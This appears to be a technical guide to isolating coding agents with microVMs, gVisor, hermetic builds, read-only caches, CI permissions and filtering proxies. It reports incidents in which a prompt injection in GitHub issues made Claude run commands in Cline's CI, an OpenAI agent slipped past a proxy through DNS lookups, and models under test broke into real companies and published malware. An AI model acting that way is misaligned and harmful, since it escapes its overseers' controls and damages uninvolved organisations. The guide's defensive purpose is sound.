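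Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of memory per virtual machine, excluding the guest's own memory. The guest's memory is usually the larger concern, because coding agents use memory in bursts. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites peaks of up to 15.4 times the average within a second or two. Kata-style systems usually allocate memory in 2 MB blocks for speed. When Wu and colleagues recorded Claude Code working on programming tasks, those blocks used 23.3% more memory on average than 4 KB blocks would have. For an agent using 1 GB, that is roughly 230 MB extra.

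How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. gVisor doesn't slow arithmetic, so the fluid simulator should run at close to normal speed once the agent has compiled it. Compiling slows down more because a build opens thousands of small files, and many of those file operations go through the gofer.

gVisor slowed one build of the C++ library Abseil by roughly 30%, based on figures in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024). Removing gVisor's seccomp filter would have saved at most 3.4 seconds, which was about 3.6% of the total build time and about 15% of the time that gVisor added. The build therefore took about 94 seconds in gVisor, of which about 23 were overhead, and would have taken about 72 without gVisor.

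Perot measured this before the improvements described later in the article, so the current figure may be lower. An earlier change had already halved the overhead on an Abseil build. Ranjan (2023) explains in *Rootfs Overlay* that gVisor now keeps changes to the container's own files inside the sandbox, where the gofer isn't needed. Folders attached from the host don't benefit, because gVisor has to check whether something outside has changed them. A user whose builds are slow could copy the source code into the container before building.

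Published gVisor performance figures can be out of date. In August 2026, a user started a thread, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, to ask why his disk tests didn't match the guide. gVisor developer Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old. It predates the faster method that gVisor now uses to intercept system calls.

The overhead hardly matters in some workloads. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40% for a group of healthcare agents and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model to reply, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds each time. The slower file access would matter much more for an agent that compiles a large C++ program all night.

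Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) reports that one container build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in a microVM. The post treats the difference as noise and concludes that the microVM adds essentially no overhead. But the test appears to have run on a Mac, where Docker already runs containers in a Linux virtual machine. If so, it compared one virtual machine with another and provides little evidence of how much overhead a virtual machine adds on Linux.

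That overhead can be high on a rented cloud server, which is usually a virtual machine already. The cloud provider's virtualisation software must intervene whenever control passes from a microVM inside that server to the host. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting increased container start-up time by 114% and cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. Their own prototype avoids much of this overhead, with delays up to 88% shorter than a Kata-style system's when both are nested, but it isn't yet a common product.

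### The cost of 1,000 fresh machines a day

If a company starts a new environment for each of 1,000 short coding tasks a day, whether the files are already on the machine matters more than the type of boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image wasn't yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack a layer with three Python packages. They also restored containers from snapshots (saved copies of a running environment), each with one package already loaded.

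| How each task gets its environment | Time per task | Time for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker boots, with nothing loaded | 0.14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| A container restores from a snapshot | 0.29 to 0.42 seconds | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Docker starts a container from an image on a solid-state drive | 0.57 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| Docker downloads the image first | 17.4 seconds | 4 hours 50 minutes |

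Even the slowest option would cost about $1 a day on a server that rents for 20 cents an hour, and $14.50 on a GPU machine that rents for $3 an hour. Price is therefore rarely a good reason to reuse an environment. The wait may be a better reason, since 17 seconds is noticeable in a task that lasts a minute.

Slower builds can add as much time as slow starts. If gVisor makes a one-minute build 30% longer, 1,000 builds a day take an extra five hours in total. A company that compiles a lot should time its own builds under each boundary before it compares boot times.

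### When the agent has to build containers

Many projects run their tests in containers, so a coding agent often needs Docker. Docker's command-line program passes each request to a background service, which normally runs with administrator rights and can give a new container access to the host's files and devices.

If an agent in a container can send requests to the host's Docker service, it has close to full control of the host. It can request a second container with far more access than its own, and the service will create it because the request looks like any other.

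Running a separate Docker service inside the agent's container avoids sharing the host's, but usually requires privileged mode. Docker's documentation, quoted in the same post, says containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon". (A daemon is a background service.)

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, gives each agent a microVM with a private Docker service inside. When the agent builds a container, the request goes to that service, which has no access to the host's containers or images. The agent has administrator rights in the microVM and can install whatever it needs. If it requests a container with access to the whole filesystem, that access covers only the microVM's filesystem.

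The drawback is that sandboxes don't share stored images, so each has to download its own, and deleting a sandbox deletes its images too. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that the company also had to write its own virtual machine monitor because Firecracker doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows, which many developers use. The post calls the resulting start-up times fast but gives no figures.

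That post's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is too strong, because Docker Sandboxes shares the project folder with the host so that the developer can see the agent's work. A git hook or build script that the agent leaves there could run outside the microVM. In a later post, Docker describes this risk and recommends reviewing the folder as if a stranger had contributed the changes. Docker can also give the agent a separate working copy on its own branch, which makes the review easier.

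### Disposable environments and snapshots

A disposable environment makes recovery simple. If the agent breaks the compiler's configuration or installs something suspicious, the user can delete the environment and start another. Deleting it doesn't undo changes to a shared project folder or stop jobs the agent has submitted elsewhere. It also destroys unfinished work, so the user has to decide in advance what to keep.

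For the simulator, the researcher could keep the source code in a repository outside the microVM and copy back only the agent's changes and test results. She could also take a snapshot after installing the compiler and libraries. A microVM snapshot records the machine's memory, processor state and devices, so restoring it brings back running programs as well as files. If the agent breaks the setup overnight, a script could restore the snapshot instead of reinstalling everything.

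Larger snapshots take longer to restore. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 container snapshots of different sizes and fitted a straight line to the results:

restore time in seconds = 0.32 + 0.0031 × size in megabytes

A 100 MB snapshot would take about 0.63 seconds to load. Loading every package an agent might want would therefore slow down each start, but leaving packages out means loading them later. Choosing the right packages in advance is hard. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

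They keep several small snapshots and pick the one with the lowest expected total time to restore it and load the imports it lacks. In their tests, start-up was 3 to 22 times faster than with existing methods using the same storage space.

A snapshot also preserves anything harmful or secret that was present when someone took it. If a cloud key was in memory, every copy will contain that key. Teams should take shared snapshots before the agent starts and before any user logs in.

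The same reasoning applies to reusing an environment for another user. The first user's files or access tokens might still be there, and a program that her agent altered would run during the next user's task. Text left in a notes file could also act as a prompt injection on the next agent. Cleaning up between users is unreliable because somebody has to know everything that changed. Using a pool of started but unused environments is nearly as fast and avoids this risk.

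### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Companies that run many agents often use Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes normally manages many identical, replaceable copies of a service, but an agent session has only one copy and needs to keep its files while the work continues.

The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project adds an object type called Sandbox for this purpose. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes it as suited to single workloads that keep their state and have a stable identity. An administrator can write a sandbox template, and a user or program can then claim a sandbox based on it. The project can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that new sessions start without delay.

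A user can't tell from the word "Sandbox" which isolation boundary she is getting. The administrator can select gVisor or Kata in the configuration. Otherwise, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

Podala Narasimha's example configuration uses gVisor and gives the sandbox no Kubernetes credentials. It also removes administrator rights, makes the system files read-only, and limits the sandbox to one processor and 1 GB of memory. Those limits suit a short Python script. A large C++ build would probably need more memory, and an agent that installs system packages would need somewhere to write them.

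Podala Narasimha recommends deleting each sandbox at the end of its session. Keeping files in the sandbox is useful during a long task, but it would be a risk if another user claimed the same sandbox next. The article reports no measurements of security or speed, so its recommendations are based on how the components are designed.

### Choosing a boundary

shayon.dev and Docker agree about the extremes. A container is enough for code that a team wrote and reviewed, and unknown code from many customers needs something stronger. They differ about an agent on a developer's own laptop. shayon.dev considers operating-system limits reasonable there, because the likely threat is a careless agent and not an attack on the kernel. Docker recommends a microVM for any agent that works without supervision, and sells one.

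Most of the failures described earlier support shayon.dev's view of the threat. The agents that deleted databases used valid permissions and didn't need to defeat a kernel. But OpenAI's long-running model did defeat its sandbox, so it is no longer safe to assume that a helpful agent won't test the limits of its sandbox. A microVM is a sensible precaution for long unattended runs, even with a single user.

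| Trust in the code | What is on the host | Tenants | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has reviewed it | Nothing sensitive | One | An ordinary container |
| Unreviewed, with a person watching | Keys or private files | One | An operating-system sandbox or a restricted container, with the keys out of reach |
| Unreviewed, with nobody watching | Keys, private files or live services | One | A microVM, or gVisor if the work makes few system calls |
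| Unreviewed | Anything | Several | gVisor or a microVM, new for each user and session |

A tenant here is a person or organisation whose data other tenants shouldn't see. Two colleagues with access to the same files may count as one tenant, while two projects with separate confidentiality agreements count as two. If the agent has to build containers, a microVM with a private Docker service is the safer choice in every row of the table.

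The researcher's overnight job belongs in the third row. It installs a stranger's library on a workstation that holds her group's cloud key, and it compiles for hours, so a microVM suits it better than gVisor. Firecracker's lack of GPU support isn't a problem here, because the agent only compiles and tests in the microVM, and the sweep runs on rented GPUs elsewhere. If her workstation can't run microVMs well, she could rent a small cloud server for the agent and delete it in the morning. The cloud provider's virtualisation would then separate the agent from her workstation without nested virtualisation.

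## Why is a build a special risk, and how is it isolated?

A build turns source code into a working program, and most builds run other people's code in the process. A separate kernel keeps that code away from the host, but the code can still corrupt the program it helps to build, send data over an open connection, or leave behind a file that runs later on a colleague's machine. Build tools have restrictions that also help, although their developers mostly wanted to make builds reliable, not secure.

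### Where a build runs unreviewed code

Build tools let packages run programs because a package often has to find a system library or generate source files before it can be compiled. A Rust package, for example, can include a file called `build.rs`. According to Rust's *Build Scripts*, the build tool Cargo compiles this file and runs it just before building the package.

Until July 2026, npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, ran install scripts automatically. One `npm install` could run scripts from every package in the project, including packages installed only because other packages needed them. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reports that GitHub, which owns npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

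npm 12 runs a dependency's install script only if the project has approved that package. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the new version also blocks the automatic compilation of packages that contain native code such as C++. By default, it refuses packages that come straight from a Git repository or a web address, partly because a Git dependency could run code even when the user had turned scripts off.

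The list of approved packages is in `package.json`, an ordinary project file, so an agent that can edit the project could itself approve a script to fix a failed installation. A reviewer should treat each new entry as permission to run a stranger's code.

The same thing happens in C++ projects. Suppose the linear-algebra library in the simulator task arrives as source code. Unreviewed code can run at each of these points:

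| Step | What runs | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the library | Any install script in the package | The library's developers |
| Configure it | A script that compiles and runs small programs to find out what the machine supports | Usually a program, from the developers' settings |
| Compile the library and the solver | Every command in the Makefiles, including code generators | The library's developers, the researcher's group and the agent |
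| Compile with a plug-in | Extra code that the compiler loads into its own process | Whoever supplied the plug-in |
| Run the tests | The edited solver and the new library | The agent and the library's developers |

Turning off install scripts affects only the first row. A harmful library can still run code when the tests load it, and in C++ that code can run before the solver's main function starts.

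### Hermetic builds in Bazel and Nix

A hermetic build gives the same result from the same source code, whatever else is installed on the machine. The build tool therefore has to control the compiler and libraries as well as the source. These controls also restrict what each step of the build can access.

Bazel, a build tool that Google developed, divides a build into actions, such as compiling one file. Each action declares its input files, the names of its outputs, its command and its environment variables. Bazel's documentation on sandboxing describes what happens next on Linux:

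1. Bazel creates a private directory that contains only the declared inputs.
2. It runs the command there and makes the rest of the file system read-only.
3. It moves the declared outputs into the project's build folder and deletes the private directory.

If the solver needs a header file (a file of shared definitions) that nobody declared, the compiler won't find it in the private directory and the build normally fails. Without a private directory, the compiler might use the wrong file. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) describes a client whose shared build machine had this problem. One build generated a header, and another build picked it up because the name matched, which caused a confusing build failure. The consequences could be worse for a simulator, because a header with the wrong physical constants might compile without an error and give wrong results.

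Nix, a package manager, is stricter. Its sandbox lets a build see only a temporary folder, a few system paths and the dependencies listed in its recipe. The build also can't reach the outside network. According to a commit message in Lix, a version of Nix, each build gets a private network connection to itself, so two builds on one machine can't contact each other.

| | Bazel on Linux | Nix on Linux |
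|---|---|---|
| What a step can read | Any file the user's account can read, if the step knows the full path | The listed dependencies, a temporary folder and a few system paths |
| What it can change | Its private directory | Its temporary folder and its outputs |
| Network by default | Allowed | Blocked, except for downloads with a known hash |

With Bazel's read access, a harmful Makefile command could still read the researcher's cloud key. According to VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, Bazel 9 also allows network access by default, so the command could then send the key out. Nix blocks both, but *the build sandbox*, a guide on a personal website, warns that Nix's sandbox "is not a security boundary". Bazel and Nix are therefore best used inside the agent's own sandbox or virtual machine, with the keys kept elsewhere.

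Combining the two can weaken Bazel's sandbox. In an ordinary Docker container, Bazel usually can't create the namespaces it needs. On a Mac, it can't start Apple's sandbox inside another one, such as the one Codex or Claude Code uses. In either case, Bazel switches to a weaker method that still creates the private directory but doesn't make other files read-only. A team can prevent this by naming the sandbox it requires, so that Bazel stops with an error if that sandbox isn't available. Running the Docker container in privileged mode would restore Bazel's sandbox but weaken the container. A microVM avoids this tradeoff because its own kernel can provide the namespaces.

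On Linux, Bazel's documentation says, sandboxed builds are rarely more than a few percent slower.

### Fetching dependencies before the build

A build without network access can't download the new library itself, so Nix allows network access in a separate download step. The recipe for that step must state in advance the hash of the file to be downloaded. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file would almost certainly change it. If the downloaded file's hash doesn't match, the step fails.

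Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* uses the phrase "carefully controlled impurity" for giving a download step a network connection. Whatever the step does with that connection, it can pass on only the exact data that the recipe describes. This protects the builds that use the file. The download step could still send data out, though Nix gives it little to send.

The hash also doesn't show that the file is safe. People often add a library by running a tool that downloads the file and prints its hash, as a reply in *When is the sandbox operational in the build process?* explains. If the agent does this and copies the hash into the recipe, every later build will check for the same file, even if that file was harmful from the start. A person should compare a new hash with one that the library's developers have published.

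Projects that don't use Nix can separate the two stages themselves. For the simulator, the harness could download the library and its dependencies without running their scripts, then close the network before the agent configures, compiles and tests. A harmful install script could still damage the build, but it would have no network connection to send out the researcher's files. Many teams download from a package mirror, an internal server that stores approved packages, so even the first stage doesn't need the public internet.

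The order of installing dependencies and restricting the network matters. Modal's *Networking and security* describes a cloud sandbox whose network limits can change while it runs. In its example, the sandbox allows all outgoing traffic while the agent installs dependencies, then limits traffic to a few sites. If the installer runs package scripts during the first stage, they have an open connection when they are least trusted. Downloading packages with scripts off, then running the approved scripts after the network closes, prevents this.

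Separating the download stage from an offline build fails when the dependency list is incomplete. Some build scripts download a compiler or a prebuilt library partway through. Offline, they stop with an error that may not mention the network. Clan's *Debugging offline Nix builds* recommends having Nix list what it would still fetch, which should be nothing if everything is already present. This check needs network access, so it belongs in the download stage. An agent that meets such an error overnight may ask to reopen the network. It is safer to add the missing item to the dependency list and repeat the download stage.

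In Bazel, the rules that download outside code can also inspect the machine and run programs already on it, without the sandbox that confines ordinary build actions (VirtusLab's *4.9.8 Hermetic Host Tooling*). A team should therefore run the download stage in the agent's sandbox too.

A successful build doesn't prove that the list of declared inputs was complete either, because in Bazel an action may have found an undeclared file by its full path. Nix names each result after a hash of the recipe. According to MyNixOS's *nix.settings.sandbox*, turning the sandbox off doesn't change that hash, so a package built without any isolation has the same name as one built with it. Zakaria (2026), in *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input*, treats this kind of omission as breaking Nix's central promise that the recipe describes the whole build.

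### Why untrusted jobs should only read a build cache

Teams share build results to avoid repeating work. Suppose the simulator has 600 source files and each takes three seconds to compile, so a full build takes 30 minutes of processor time. If the agent changes 12 files and downloads the other results from a shared cache, the build takes 36 seconds of processor time plus the time for the downloads.

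Before running an action, Bazel hashes the action's inputs, command and environment variables. It looks up that hash in an index, which lists the output files from an earlier run. Bazel then downloads those files from a store that names each file by the hash of its contents. Nobody can replace a file in the store unnoticed, because the contents would no longer match the name. But *Bazel remote caching* points out that the index has no such protection, so anyone who can write to it can link an action to the wrong result.

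A false entry then reaches everyone who builds the same code. A colleague's source files would look correct, and rebuilding wouldn't help because Bazel would download the same wrong result.

This can also happen by accident. Bazel's caching documentation warns that if someone edits a file during a build, Bazel may upload an invalid result. A coding agent could easily do this by editing the solver while a build runs in the background. Bazel also doesn't track compilers installed outside the project, so if the agent upgrades the compiler in its sandbox, its results may have the same hashes as results its colleagues built with the old version.

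The cache is hard to clean up because it doesn't record which build produced each file. The team may have to delete everything, which Bazel's page on sandboxing calls "not a feasible solution" for a shared cache.

An agent should therefore read from the cache but not write to it. Bazel's documentation suggests that a team might allow writes only from its continuous integration (CI) system, the servers that automatically build and test each change. A Bazel setting stops a user's machine from uploading results, but the agent may be able to edit the file that contains this setting. So the cache server should enforce the limit by giving the agent a read-only credential. The agent can keep a private cache for its own repeated builds, so the main drawback is that CI has to compile the agent's changes again.

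### Files that run after the agent has finished

A command that the agent adds to a Makefile can run later outside the sandbox, for example when the researcher types `make` the next morning. A git hook left in a shared project folder carries the same risk.

A code editor can sometimes run build scripts without anyone starting a build. In 2022, JetBrains announced in *Evaluating Build Scripts in the IntelliJ Rust Plugin* that an extension for its code editor would run Rust build scripts by default. The editor needs the code these scripts generate, but a developer who opens an agent's branch just to read it could run the agent's build script. Protected folders, such as the one for git hooks, cover only a few of the files that can cause code to run this way.

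A reviewer should check the files that can run commands before reading changes to the solver's arithmetic. These files include build scripts, package lists, test settings and CI configuration files. If the changes are too long to read carefully, the team can build them in a second sandbox, such as a fresh virtual machine with no keys, no outside network and read-only access to the cache.

CI needs the same care because it often holds the keys for publishing software. According to the newsletter Main Branch, since 11 June 2026 pull requests opened by GitHub's automation account can run a project's CI, but only after someone with write access approves them. That rule may not help if an agent uses the researcher's account, since GitHub would treat the pull request as hers. Giving the agent a separate account makes such rules possible.

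### The attacks on Nx and Cline

On 26 August 2025, someone published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with 4.6 million downloads a week. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that the malware tried to steal access tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets and upload them to public GitHub repositories. The malware used coding agents already on the victim's machine, including Claude and Gemini, to search for sensitive files.

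A flaw in the project's CI had let the attackers steal the token used to publish Nx. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, puts the exposure at four hours, while Kurmi (2025), a security company founder, puts it at just over five. Some victims hadn't chosen to install anything; Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that an Nx editor extension had installed the malicious versions by itself. Two days after the release, the attackers used stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

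Malware on a developer's machine can use her coding agent too. Permission rules in the agent's settings offer little protection, because a program running under her account can usually change them. A network limit might not have stopped the uploads either, since many developers allow connections to GitHub. Keeping the keys out of the environment where packages run would have protected them in either case.

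In the second case, the agent was part of the weakness. Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up Claude in December 2025 to sort its GitHub issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that anyone could open an issue and that Claude could run shell commands while reading it. Instructions hidden in an issue could therefore make Claude run commands on Cline's CI system. The sorting job had read-only access to the source code, but it shared a writable cache with the release job, which held the publishing tokens.

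The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public 39 days later, and then removed the job within half an hour. While replacing the tokens, someone deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished. On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program with an install script that added OpenClaw, another AI agent, to users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours.

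Cline describes the addition as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but *MAL-2026-1380*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists the release as malicious. Both give the same account of what the release did. Users had good reason to object to an agent they hadn't asked for, and the same token could have been used to release something much worse.

A short delay before installing new releases would have avoided both attacks. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited at least three days before suggesting an ordinary new version, though it still proposes security fixes immediately. Dependabot's delay doesn't apply when an agent installs a package directly, so the researcher would have to set one in her package manager. A delay protects her only if someone else notices the attack before it ends.

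### What an agent in continuous integration should have

Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in CI while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving a shell to "every GitHub user". Cline has removed the job and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell. It also no longer uses caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

GitHub made a similar change for all its users in June 2026. Jobs that outsiders can start can no longer write to the cache of a project's main branch (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would probably have closed the route from Cline's issue-sorting job to its release job.

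The change came a month after a cache attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. None of the three weaknesses in the official record involves an AI agent, but the attack shows a limit of the advice that followed the Nx and Cline incidents. Both projects had moved to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular CI job and the project keeps no long-lived token. TanStack already used this method, and the attackers published through it. Removing the stored token helps, but an attacker who controls the release job can still publish.

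How much access an agent needs depends on its job:

| The agent's job in CI | What it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Sort issues from the public | The text of the issue and permission to add labels | A shell, or any key that can publish |
| Repair a failed build | The source code, a shell and read-only access to the cache | Publishing keys, or permission to merge |
| Prepare a release | The list of changes and permission to propose a version | The ability to publish without a person's approval |

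npm can now enforce the last restriction. With staged publishing, a CI job uploads the release, but it becomes public only after a person approves it with a second form of identification. Projects have to choose this for now. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) says that from about January 2027, tokens that skip the second form of identification will no longer be able to publish directly.

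The approval is useful only if the person compares the release with the previous one. At Cline, that comparison would have been quick because the releases differed only in the version number and one added install script.

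## How is an agent's network access limited?

In the simulator task, the agent can edit, compile and test the solver on one machine. It needs the network only to install the linear-algebra library and submit the sweep, so the limits on egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) can be strict for most of the night. But a permitted site can pass data on, and a limit may be missing even when everyone believes it is in place. In 2026, models from four companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests because a connection that the companies thought was closed was open.

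### Four network settings

Most setups use one of four network settings. The third is an allowlist, a list of destinations the agent is permitted to reach. Requests to any other destination are refused or referred to a person.

| Setting | What the agent's commands can contact | Installing the library | Submitting the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside the sandbox | Works only if someone has already downloaded it | Fails |
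| Package mirror only | One internal server that stores packages | Works if the mirror has the library | Fails |
| Allowlist | The listed sites | Works if the package registry is listed | Works if the cloud provider is listed |
| Open | Any site | Works | Works |

Once the download stage is complete, the agent can compile and test code under all four. If a program outside the sandbox submits the sweep, the agent's commands need network access only to the mirror.

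Even when the agent's commands have no network access, the harness must reach the model's servers. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only this connection and keeping its key outside the environment.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover its built-in web-fetching tool, so separate permission rules control which sites that tool can visit. To block a site completely, the researcher has to block it in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules.

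### How a filtering proxy works

Claude Code enforces its allowlist with a filtering proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of the commands in the sandbox:

1. The sandbox starts with no network route of its own. According to Anthropic, the only way out is a local socket that leads to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. When a command needs a website, it sends the site's name to the proxy.
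3. If the site is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.
4. If the site isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user.

A program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything, because it has no other route. The limit therefore applies even to an address inside the compiled solver, which a rule that matches command text would miss.

Asking a person to approve new sites brings back the problems of approval prompts. The person can tell little from a site's name about what a program will send there, and each permanent approval adds to the list of allowed sites. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse unlisted sites without asking, and Anthropic also provides a list of blocked sites that overrides any broader permission. An immediate refusal suits an unattended job better than a prompt because the agent can report the error and continue with other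 work.

### What a domain list does not control

The proxy controls where an agent can send data but not what data it sends. In the Nx attack, for example, the malware uploaded stolen keys to GitHub, a site many developers allow for downloads.

Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt web traffic, which is normally encrypted, and it relies on the site name that the program supplies. Anthropic therefore warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites that aren't on the list. Users who need more protection can connect their own proxy, which decrypts the traffic and could, for example, permit downloads but refuse uploads. That proxy would handle every password and key in the traffic, so it would need careful protection.

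Requests are easier to check when they are all of one kind. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all communication with git servers and can check that the agent pushes only to the branch set for its session. This lets the agent use GitHub without being able to push to other branches.

Name lookups are another gap. Before a program can connect to a site by name, it needs the site's numerical address. To find it, the computer usually sends the name to a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), which may pass the query to other servers on the internet. If the resolver accepts any name and forwards the queries, a program in the sandbox can use them to exchange small amounts of data with outside servers, even when the proxy blocks every website.

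On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap of this kind, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had intended the agent to search only a stored copy of the web. The web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but weak filtering of name lookups let it question the chatbot anyway. OpenAI wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

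OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after an earlier incident in July were insufficient. OpenAI has since limited DNS lookups to a short list of names and added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent. The simulator's sandbox could go further and have no DNS resolver if the proxy looks up the permitted names itself.

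### What a permitted service can reach

A service on the allowlist may be able to reach systems that the sandbox can't. For example, a package mirror usually contacts public registries to fetch new packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an agent that takes control of a permitted service can reach everything that service can. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped through flaws in a package service and, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports, compromised parts of another company's systems.

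Teams usually judge an entry on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab wants them to consider the service's own connections as well, and recommends four measures:

- Block the functions that a build never uses. Installing a library requires only downloads, so the sandbox doesn't need access to the mirror's administration functions or its function for renewing access tokens.
- Limit the mirror's own connections to the registries it serves.
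- Monitor the mirror. Builds normally make short connections and small downloads, so a long connection, a large upload or a run of requests for missing packages should raise an alert.
- Secure any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were on the public internet.

Limiting the mirror's connections probably helps most, because the limit can hold even if the agent finds an unknown flaw. But some public registries accept uploads, so the agent could still use the mirror to send data out. A group whose dependencies rarely change could fill its mirror in advance and then disconnect it from the internet.

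The models in OpenAI's test were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. An agent trying to speed up a solver is much less likely to attack a package server. But the same measures also protect the mirror from a harmful package running in the sandbox, so they are useful even if the agent behaves well.

### The Irregular evaluations

Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks before release. Its tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were told there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the live internet.

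The table below uses the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's come from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment that added a fourth incident. OpenAI's comes from a statement it published on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's statement appears in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Google's in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

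| Model | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target, where it took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The public registry for Python packages, where it published malware that ran on 15 systems, and then a security company's database | No |
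| Anthropic's internal research model | A company's application and cloud account | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |
| Anthropic's early version of Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | No; it broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| An OpenAI model | A website with the same name as the fictional target, which it operated with credentials it had found | OpenAI did not say |
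| A Meta model | A third-party service with a security flaw | Meta did not say |
| Google's Gemini | Three companies, through a guessed password at one and publicly exposed login details at the others | Yes, in all three cases |

Meta's case is the least clear. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details of what its model did. The Information, citing unnamed sources, said the model had altered the other company's internal environment.

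Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular considers the four companies' disclosures a single issue and told the companies about it in late July. The first public disclosure was on 30 July, and Google confirmed its cases only in September, so the disclosures could give the impression that models are escaping more and more often.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. This doesn't fully fit Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The matching name explains why some models chose a particular victim, but the cause shared by all the cases is the open network connection. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

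Telling a model that it has no internet access can also make an open connection more dangerous. In incidents Anthropic reported, Claude often treated the real systems it found as part of the simulation. Tech Trenches, a software engineering blog, notes that a sentence in the prompt was what separated the simulation from production. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had also misread strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

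Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still makes sense, but the description becomes false and may mislead the model about what its actions will affect. The researcher can apply the same advice to her CLAUDE.md file, though neither sentence would block network access.

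Google said it hadn't needed to announce the Gemini cases because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after entering three companies' systems. A model that stops once may not stop again. When Anthropic reran its research model from points where it had stopped, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

### The AI Security Institute's open-internet runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

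| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

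AISI's virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. But the virtual machines couldn't protect anyone else, because the agents were using a connection that AISI had given them. A microVM would have the same limit in the simulator task. It can protect the researcher's workstation, but it doesn't restrict traffic on a connection she leaves open.

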